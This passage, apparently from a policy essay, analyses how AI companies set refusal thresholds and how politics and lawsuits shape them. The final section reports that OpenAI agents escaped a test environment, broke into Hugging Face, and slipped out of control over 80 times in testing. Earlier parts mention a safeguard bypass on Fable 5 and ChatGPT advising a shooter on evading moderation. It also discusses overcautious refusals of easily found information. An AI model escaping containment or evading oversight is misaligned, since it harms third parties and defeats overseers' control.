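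Measuring this uplift would require different methods from the laboratory trials, because researchers could not ethically assign potential murderers to an encouraging chatbot. They could instead run randomised trials on milder attitudes, such as whether a chatbot makes people more willing to retaliate in an imaginary quarrel. Developers could also compare how real conversations about violence develop before and after a change in the model's replies. Both methods would be incomplete, but a test that only checks whether the model revealed dangerous facts would miss nearly all of the effect.

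### What counts as significant

The companies' biology thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which the frameworks mostly don't define. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote many of these thresholds, acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement and that this makes companies hard to compare. Stelling and colleagues note that Amazon uses "material uplift" for both cyber and CBRN. But the cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker and the CBRN threshold concerns a non-expert, so the shared phrase doesn't make them equally strict.

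Gupta and colleagues' 10% rule is an improvement because they fixed it in advance and other researchers can repeat the test. But it requires the same increase however much damage an attack could do. Under the break-even rule, an uplift is significant if it makes the harm of answering exceed the benefit, so the threshold should be lower for more severe harms. With the severities from the earlier table, a $10 benefit and one malicious asker in a thousand, an answer about violence should count as significant if it adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success, and an answer about biology if it adds 1 in 10 million.

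No trial could detect an increase of 1 in 10 million directly. Even with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. A finding of "no significant uplift" in biology can therefore be statistically correct even if the real uplift is large enough to justify a strict filter. The finding doesn't show that such an uplift exists, and a company that relies on one to justify a filter should publish its estimate and explain how it got there.

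### The rising baseline

A company that compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a large total increase in risk. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1% before AI, each new model adds one percentage point, and the company treats any increase below two points as insignificant. Ten releases in a row would pass the test, even though the attacker's chance would have risen to 11%. If the company compared each model with the original 1% instead, the second release would fail, because the total increase would have reached two points.

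Raman and colleagues warn that this practice could let the total risk from AI grow exponentially. They call it a "slippery slope" when developers of open-weight models compare each release with their previous one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that developers use inconsistent baselines, which makes the growth harder to notice. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that each developer state whether its baseline includes existing AI models.

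Comparing a model with a competitor's creates the same problem across companies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' frameworks allowed for such comparisons in October 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI promised to disclose any weakening of its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the competitor's. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to know the capabilities and safeguards of the competitor's model, and companies often don't publish enough for others to judge either. An attacker can also combine two models that are each fairly safe alone.

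The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline keeps the standard from shifting but may become too rigid as the world changes. If in 2035 a company still compared its models with the tools of 2021, it might block answers that search engines had given for a decade.

Much of this disagreement disappears if companies use each baseline for a different decision. A company deciding whether to refuse a request needs to know what the refusal would prevent today. Governments and companies judging whether AI has made the world too dangerous need to compare today's world with the world before AI. A company can reasonably conclude both that one refusal would achieve nothing and that the industry as a whole has gone too far. The remedy then has to be a rule for the whole industry.

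### How well strictness matches the evidence

If companies set their filters by measured uplift alone, cyber would probably be the strictest domain. Attackers already use AI there, and it helps them carry out more attacks. The evidence for strictly limiting help with complete attacks is much stronger than the evidence for limiting help with routine debugging or with small tasks that open models can do.

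Biology has the strictest filters, but the practical uplift researchers have measured there is modest and uncertain. The case for those filters relies on newer models' skill at written tasks, Anthropic's own assessments and the size of a possible epidemic. These reasons may be enough, but they support filtering virology more strongly than they support the near-total block at Fable 5's launch.

Leniency about ordinary firearms is consistent with what is known, because the information is easy to find. The same leniency would not be consistent for guidance systems or large explosives, and Anthropic has begun to filter some of that work. For violence, companies have chosen a threshold without knowing how much AI help adds to what an attacker can do, and their tests for harmful information would not detect it if the main danger is encouragement.

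## Whether political attention sets the thresholds

Political salience is the attention a harm gets from the public, the press and officials. If it sets the thresholds, we would expect companies and governments to get stricter after a publicised event even when they have learned nothing from it about how often the harm occurs, how bad it is or how much a model adds to the risk. We would also expect them to ignore equally dangerous requests that get no such attention.

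Under the break-even rule, an event should move a threshold only if it changes somebody's estimate of the risks or benefits. Political attention and new information are hard to separate as explanations because events that make headlines often bring both. A shooting planned with a chatbot frightens people, and it is also evidence that such shootings happen. The best test cases are therefore ones where somebody checked whether the event had revealed a new danger.

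### Why some risks frighten people more

Psychologists have known for decades that the public and experts rank risks differently. In *Rating the Risks*, an early study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, experts and three groups of lay people ranked 30 activities and technologies. The experts' rankings closely followed the annual deaths from each, but the lay rankings followed them only moderately. Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, whereas an official safety study put the immediate deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300.

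Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes two groups of characteristics behind such judgements, dread and unfamiliarity. According to the course notes in Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, people dread risks that are catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfairly distributed and hard to reduce, and find risks unfamiliar when they are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by scientists. An engineered epidemic has nearly all of these features, whereas a handgun is deadly but old, visible and well understood.

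Public fear could explain why companies are strict about biology, but not why they are lenient about guns. All three lay groups in *Rating the Risks* considered handguns highly risky. If public fear were enough, firearms would have strict rules too. They probably don't because millions of Americans own guns and would resent a chatbot that refused to discuss them, while few voters care about access to virology. Political attention can therefore keep a threshold loose as well as make it strict.

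Attention can also grow out of proportion to the danger. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) try to explain why events that experts rate as fairly minor can cause strong public concern and large social and economic effects. They argue that the reaction depends on psychology, social institutions and culture as well as on the hazard.

### Inconsistency without politics

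Thresholds can also become inconsistent without any pressure. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001) that people judge a harm mainly by comparing it with others of the same kind. A serious business fraud seems outrageous next to other frauds, but people often change their minds about how much punishment it deserves when they have to compare it directly with a case of physical injury.

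A second problem arises when people turn a moral judgement into a number. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Texans eligible for jury service largely agreed on how to rank injury cases by how much punishment they deserved. A simple formula predicted the damages they would award in 28 cases:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness × severity × translation factor.

The translation factor converts outrage into dollars, and most people have no shared sense of what it should be. Two equally outraged juries can therefore award very different sums.

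An AI company faces the same problem when it chooses a classifier's cut-off for "dangerous". Suppose its biology and cyber teams both score requests from 0 to 10, and a given score means the same level of danger to each team. The biology team blocks everything above 3, and the cyber team blocks everything above 6. Each policy looks sensible on its own because it treats worse requests more strictly, so nobody would notice the difference without comparing the two.

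Sunstein and colleagues found this pattern in the fines that US agencies impose. Within one agency, worse violations usually carry higher fines, but the fines make little sense when compared across agencies. The pattern persists because apparently nobody is pressing for consistency across agencies. If AI thresholds differ for the same reason, the differences should change little from year to year, whereas thresholds driven by salience should move after publicised events.

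Sunstein and colleagues also partly blame the lack of comparisons across fields for large differences in what regulations cost per life saved. The best-known figures come from *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs and co-authors, 1995), which collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Taken literally, these figures imply that the money spent on a typical toxin rule could save almost 150 times as many years of life in medicine.

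The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has criticised such league tables, most prominently in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), which examined an earlier table of costs per life saved. Many of the most expensive rules in it had never taken effect, so they did not reflect actual government spending. The table also left out benefits such as preventing non-fatal illnesses, and it discounted lives saved in the future. Suppose a rule costs $10 million today and prevents ten deaths from cancer in 30 years. Without discounting, that is $1 million per life. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the cost of saving the same ten people rises to about $17 million per life.

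Heinzerling's criticism shows how a comparison can exaggerate gaps in regulators' spending, though it doesn't show that they spend consistently. The same mistakes are possible in comparing AI refusal policies. A table that compared Fable 5's launch filter for biology with today's rules on guns would use a setting that Anthropic replaced after two months. A table of refusals alone would leave out the value of the research that the filters prevent.

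### The export controls on Fable 5

The clearest test of political attention's influence is in cybersecurity. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had warned officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Because Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that this shutdown was the goal.

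Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things without a bypass. Fortune (2026) reports that the argument did not persuade officials, who maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Cybersecurity experts later agreed with Anthropic in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem.

The government's account differs from Anthropic's on other points. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the warning. Trump adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, according to Tom's Hardware.

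| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account, or that of sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass exposed | The full cyber abilities of the stronger model | Routine defensive work that weaker models could also do |
| How Anthropic responded | It brushed off the first warnings and refused a fix | Officials gave no details at first and wanted Fable 5 withdrawn within 90 minutes; Anthropic never refused a fix |
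| Quality of the safeguards | Government testers found the first changes insufficient | Government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, appears on both sides of the last row. Both statements could be true if its testers thought the safeguards were strong by industry standards but still too weak for this model. Axios reports that the National Security Agency also judged the first changes inadequate, so the demand for more fixes did not come only from politicians.

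If Anthropic is right about what the bypass exposed, the controls look like a response to political attention. The order covered two models from one company, while other models that could do the same work stayed on sale. A rule based on the danger of that work would have covered either every model that could do it or none of them.

The government's best reply is that the bypass might have led to something worse. Fable 5 is far better at hacking than its rivals were, so a bypass of its filters matters more than a bypass of a weaker model's. As a rough guide to the stakes, Anterola and colleagues estimate that safety filters on an earlier Mythos model prevent $28.6 billion of harm a year. If there was a 1% chance that the bypass would lead to a complete failure of similar filters, keeping Fable 5 offline for 20 days avoided about $16 million of expected harm. If a million honest users each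 valued the model at $1 a day, losing it over the same period cost them $20 million.

If the chance of complete failure was 10%, the shutdown would have avoided about $157 million of harm and been worth it on these assumptions. The decision therefore depended on how likely the bypass was to spread to dangerous tasks. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, which could have answered that question, but the official's account includes no results. Anthropic named the models it had tested and described what they could do, so the public evidence favours Anthropic's account.

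Officials also worried about who might use the models. Their letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Concern about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly contributed too, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). On June 26 the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who the users were.

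But the order went beyond hostile governments to cover every foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic. Mayer Brown calls this scope unprecedented for rules about military intelligence. The Commerce Department had also long treated remote access to software as outside export law. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" when the government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. These conditions would be useful after any release, but they don't set a level of capability or risk that would justify another shutdown, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring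 the controls back.

Trust and timing probably mattered too. Officials said the dispute had damaged their trust in Anthropic, and several sources told Fox Business that the government saw the release as the first test of the AI executive order Trump had signed ten days before the controls. If the administration wanted to show that the order had force, it had a reason to act quickly regardless of what the bypass could do.

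The episode supports the idea that officials' attention can tighten a threshold, but not that public alarm did so here, because Amazon warned officials privately and the shutdown caused much of the publicity. It also explains only part of Fable 5's strictness in cyber. Anthropic had already chosen its widest safety margin before the launch, and the new classifier added to it by blocking more harmless coding.

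### Firearms and publicised shootings

For firearms, public attention came first. Police said an 18-year-old killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account without telling the police.

In April 2026, OpenAI set out its rules on violence in *Our commitment to community safety*. Like the Model Spec, the rules allowed neutral facts about violence but not operational detail. Trained staff reviewed flagged conversations, and OpenAI notified the police of imminent and credible threats to others.

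In October OpenAI went much further, as Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety*. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looks harmless and the user has shown no violent intent. For users of all ages, it will give less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. This applies whatever the user's reason and even if the information is available elsewhere online.

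Under OpenAI's new limits on weapons information, a 16-year-old who hunts deer and a historian who studies massacres will both get worse answers. Withholding information that an attacker can easily find elsewhere protects nobody under the simple break-even rule. The limits also came after months of publicity about chatbots and violence. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) links them to growing scrutiny of the risks to young users and of companies' role in detecting threats.

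However, OpenAI may be trying to avoid encouraging violence rather than to withhold facts. A chatbot that compares death tolls could strengthen a user's admiration for past killers. OpenAI will also let ChatGPT end conversations with users who appear fixated on violence.

The rule for teenagers is harder to explain this way. Bloomberg reported that, in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI found a worrying account and didn't tell the police. Better reporting of threats would address that failure, but refusing to tell a teenager with no violent intent how a rifle works would not. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but that number alone can't show whether threats are becoming more common. OpenAI may have seen other evidence in its records. The lawsuits over the shooting also gave the company a legal reason to tighten its rules.

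The pressure increased on December 3, when 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they complained that OpenAI's policies don't specifically mention firearms and only ban using ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use".

The policy's omission of the word "firearms" is weak evidence of leniency, because "weapons" includes guns and OpenAI's models all refused when Zhang and colleagues asked how to make a gun from household items. Outsiders could more easily check a written policy that names firearms, but naming them might not change many of the models' answers.

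The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold advice on modifying guns illegally, avoiding background checks and building untraceable weapons. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user can't cancel by calling the conversation role play. They also ask for human review of high-risk conversations, referral of serious threats, and published and audited firearm policies.

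Most of these proposals target illegal acts or signs of intent, so they fit the break-even rule better than OpenAI's restriction on teenagers does. People who ask how to avoid a background check are much more likely to be dangerous than people who ask how to clean a rifle, and the prosecutors' proposals would not restrict answers about cleaning a rifle.

The letters offer thinner evidence, citing three cases: the Canadian shooting and suicides in Florida and Texas. These cases justify an investigation, but they don't show how often chatbots contribute to gun deaths or whether these deaths would have happened anyway.

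The companies have had little time to respond to the letter, but researchers could test its effect by recording how models answer matched questions about guns, knives and arson now, then repeating the questions in 2027. If the models become stricter only about guns, and no company has published evidence that guns are the greater danger, political attention would be the best explanation.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

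Political pressure can also push a company to remove limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

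The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

In a single year, the same administration demanded stricter limits on what the public could get from Claude and opposed limits on the military's use of it. Some observers suspected that the export controls were part of the same dispute, which Sacks denied, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the first senior official to hear Amazon's warning, had been working to repair relations with Anthropic. His involvement makes it less likely that the controls were simply revenge,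 although other officials may have had different motives.

A company can justify different thresholds for different customers. Suppose an anonymous user and an engineer at a defence ministry both ask for help with software that guides a drone. The ministry has checked the engineer's background, and the country may need the drone to defend itself. As with Anthropic's vetted scientists, the chance of malice is lower and the benefit is higher, so a company could help the engineer and refuse the anonymous user without being inconsistent.

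The argument is much weaker for mass surveillance. Vetting protects against people who lie about their purpose, but the stated purpose of surveillance may itself be harmful. The break-even formula includes only harm from malicious askers, so a company would have to add the harm that an authorised user does to other people while following orders. A government that makes a mistake with autonomous weapons can also cause more damage than an individual, which raises *S*.

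The government can reply that elected officials and courts, rather than a software company, should decide what the military may do. That is a serious argument about who should set the threshold, but it doesn't show that the right threshold is no restriction. Congress could ban the same uses by law and prevent the same harm.

### When attention is a good reason

Reacting to a publicised event is sometimes rational. Suppose a company thinks chatbots are equally likely to contribute to an average of one mass shooting a year or one every ten years. If at least one such shooting happens in the next year, the company should then think the higher rate about 87% likely, because the chance of this was 63% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one. Its expected number of shootings per year rises from 0.55 to 0.88.

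This justifies somewhat more caution, but not a rule many times stricter. More articles about the same shooting would add no evidence unless they revealed new facts about what the chatbot did. A company that gets stricter with each new headline is responding to coverage, even if its first reaction was reasonable.

Public fear can also reflect values that death counts don't measure. For example, people may object more to a risk that strangers impose on them than to one they choose. Slovic concluded that public attitudes to risk contain wisdom as well as error. Such concerns could raise *S*, as aversion to disasters could, provided the company weighted them equally in every domain.

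There is also a democratic argument. The people who bear the risk never agreed to let a few companies decide how much is acceptable, and elected officials have a better claim to speak for them. But a reaction to one frightening event is a poor guide to what the public wants overall. Sunstein and colleagues argue that when people judge cases one at a time, their judgements form a pattern they would reject if they saw it as a whole.

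They recommend "coherence commissions" that would compare decisions across fields and correct the worst anomalies. A similar body for AI could show members of the public matched requests about viruses, malware and guns, along with the estimated harms and benefits, and ask which ones a model should answer. Its verdict would deserve more weight than a burst of anger about any one of these topics. Agreement might still be difficult. Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice who had served on the US Sentencing Commission, once said the commission had not worked out a rational ranking of all crimes because it couldn't.

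### Biology rules that came first

Companies were already strict about biology before legislators wrote it into AI laws. OpenAI's March 2023 safety report for GPT-4 describes tests of whether the model could help people make biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for stronger safeguards for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, with bioweapons as a leading example. Neither company was responding to a publicised attack that used a chatbot.

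For biology, the political attention seems to have come at least partly from the companies themselves. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two or three years. Two years later, the California Legislature used existing company frameworks as a model for its own law.

Salience may still have had some influence. The anthrax letters and Covid-19 had made biological threats frightening before 2023, and the people who wrote the first rules had lived through both. That fear may have led them to consider pathogens before guns or fraud.

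Anthropic's later decisions are easier to explain by changes in its safeguards than by political attention. It loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, when a better classifier allowed it to, even though biological weapons were still on every state's list of catastrophic risks.

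## Whether fear of lawsuits sets the thresholds

In October 2026, OpenAI restricted what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. It was already defending dozens of lawsuits over a single shooting. A company that might have to pay damages for its users' crimes has a reason to refuse some requests. If fear of lawsuits sets the thresholds, we would expect companies to be strictest where victims are most likely to sue and win, which may not be where the expected harm is greatest.

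### How a developer could be liable for a user's crime

American victims who sue over a user's crime can rely on several legal theories. The rules vary by state, but the main elements are similar.

| Theory | What the claimant has to prove | Hardest point against an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the victim a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused the injury | Whether the company owes a duty to strangers whom a user attacks |
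| Product liability | A defect, such as an unsafe design, caused the injury | Whether a chatbot's answer is a product at all |
| Duty to warn | The company had a special relationship with a dangerous person, knew of a serious threat and told nobody | Whether a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users |
| Aiding and abetting | The company knew about the wrong and gave substantial help or encouragement | Whether the company knew |

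People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from another person's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Many people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, but OpenAI's staff never see most of ChatGPT's conversations, whereas a therapist knows a few dozen patients personally.

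In product liability cases, courts often ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design without making the product much worse or more expensive. This test resembles the break-even rule, and it could let plaintiffs use a company's own filters as evidence against it. A shooting victim might argue that a company able to build a classifier for biology could have built one for violence.

The victim would first have to convince the court that the chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would settle this by designating frontier developers as manufacturers. Under the bill, courts would consider a developer's testing and control mechanisms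 when deciding whether a model was defective.

Causation is difficult to prove because the user commits the crime. In a civil case, the victim usually has to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the company's conduct. Suppose a chatbot's answer raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 15%. Ten of every 15 successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, so there is only a one-in-three chance that the answer made the difference in a particular case. To win on statistics alone, the victim would have to show that the answer at least doubled the attacker's chance. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is that AI made novices in a laboratory 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which implies a 29% chance that AI made the difference in a particular success.

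A record of the conversation can be much stronger evidence. If an attacker followed a chatbot's plan step by step, a jury may not need statistics.

The victim also has to show that the crime was foreseeable. Any large AI company can foresee that somebody will misuse its model, but a duty to warn depends on what it knew about a particular user. A company that flags a violent user will find it harder to argue that it could not have known the user was dangerous. Liability could therefore encourage companies to monitor less, unless courts also hold them responsible for what reasonable monitoring would have found.

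### Free speech and platform immunity

The First Amendment protects most speech about crime, including some instructions. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which an AI company would not do.

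It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output is the company's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide. The judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the output of the chatbot Character.AI as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for information that somebody else provided, so victims can rarely sue a social network over a stranger's post. The law fits chatbots poorly because they write their own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law in Congress, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A company could argue that an answer only repeats what other people have published, but this is more convincing for a quotation from a news article than for a personalised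 attack plan.

The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and Congress may change the law first. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026 that would affect both AI liability and Section 230, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026).

### What liability predicts

A company that cared only about lawsuits would use a different break-even share from the one that is best for society. Let *q* be the chance that victims of a successful attack win in court, *A* the company's assets, and *b* what the company earns from answering one honest asker. Its break-even share is

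*m*\* = *b* / (*u*·*q*·min(*S*, *A*) + *b*),

where min(*S*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The next table uses invented numbers for a company worth $100 billion. An honest asker gains $10 from an answer, and the company earns 10 cents.

| | Violence | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of success (*u*) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Severity (*S*) | $10 million | $1 trillion |
| Chance that victims win (*q*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
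| Most the company can pay per attack | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Break-even share for society | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Break-even share for the company | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Under these assumptions, the company is ten times too strict about violence, because honest users get nearly all the benefit of an answer and rarely sue over a refusal. It is 100 times too lenient about biology, because victims would struggle to trace an epidemic to a conversation and the company could not pay for the damage.

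Liability should therefore make companies strictest about harms that are frequent, easy to trace to a conversation and suffered by identifiable people. It should deter them least where the damages exceed their assets, because they would be "judgment proof", meaning unable to pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only $100 billion, so its expected liability is at most $10 million a year. A filter that costs $50 million a year and removes the risk would save society twice what it costs, but installing it would leave the company $40 million a year worse off. If the catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage instead, the expected harm would rise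 to $1 billion a year, but the company's expected liability would not change.

Some proposals would make it easier for victims of a catastrophe to win lawsuits. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute argues this would give developers a strong reason to make models safe before release. Strict liability raises *q* in the formula but leaves *A* unchanged.

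Strict liability can give a judgment-proof company less reason to be careful than negligence does. Suppose a filter costs $8 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it reduces the company's expected payments from $10 million to $5 million, so installing it would lose money. Under negligence, if courts accept the filter as reasonable care, it eliminates the company's liability and saves $10 million. This advantage depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, which is difficult with a new technology. Compulsory insurance could also help, although an insurer may not be able to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster either.

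By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would apparently shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety protocols and transparency reports. This would further weaken liability in the domains where it already deters least.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The largest group of cases concerns the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which killed eight people and wounded 27. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged the shooter's account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to contact the police, and leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another.

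*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that families filed seven lawsuits in April and that teachers and students who survived filed 30 more in September. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that they also allege OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone.

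British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended calling the police and that leaders overruled them, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It wants compensation for its costs, including a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

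OpenAI has maintained that the account did not meet its internal threshold for a police report. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argues in its motion to dismiss the suits that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. OpenAI also accuses the claimants of quoting the conversations selectively and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

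The claimants allege that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that the shooter complained about the new versions after a series of safer responses, said she would switch to another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

If these figures are correct, they are good evidence that OpenAI did not simply let ChatGPT help her, but they do not show what ChatGPT said when it did answer. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told her how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. In December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep all the chat excerpts in the court filings secret. She allowed the parties to black out specific guidance on making weapons, which suggests that the filings contain some.

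Foreseeability is the claimants' strongest point, because OpenAI's own staff had noticed the danger. Causation is harder to prove, because eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, and the claimants would have to show that the police, if warned, would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", but the apology does not establish that the law required a warning.

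OpenAI also wants the cases heard in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). Moving them there could make them much cheaper for OpenAI, since Canadian courts limit damages for pain and suffering. The province argues that they should be heard in California because OpenAI allegedly made its decision at its headquarters there.

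### The Florida State University case

In April 2025 a gunman carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

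Unless the widow can show that somebody at OpenAI had noticed the gunman, the company's argument about knowledge is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, and her case depends more on what ChatGPT told him. A court could then find OpenAI liable for unsafe answers without creating a duty to call the police.

Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the allegation is true, the case has a named victim and a conversation that the claimants can show to a jury, which are the features that should worry a company most.

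### Changes to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI published its rules on threats of violence in April, the same month as the first Tumbler Ridge suits. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said the company had still not taken meaningful steps. OpenAI tightened the rules in October, after the number of suits had risen sharply.

Liability helps explain why OpenAI now withholds information that is easy to find elsewhere. If a teenager asks ChatGPT about rifles and later shoots somebody, the victim's lawyers can show the answer to a jury. OpenAI could argue that the answer made no difference, but it would still have to pay for a defence and might lose. If ChatGPT refuses, the lawyers have no answer to show the jury, even if the refusal did not make the shooting less likely.

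The lawsuits and the bad publicity arrived together, so the timing alone does not show which one caused OpenAI's policy changes. But the changes closely match the claims. The claimants say OpenAI should have called the police and should not have helped the shooter, and OpenAI has expanded its rules on threats and restricted advice about weapons.

### When the model itself attacks

California's suit against OpenAI concerns an attack that no user requested. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

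The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models without proper oversight, knowing they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

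Causation should be easier to prove here than in the shooting cases, because no human criminal stood between the model and the victim. The financial threat is harder to judge, because it depends on how the court counts violations. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it works, which could cost more than the penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes these demands.

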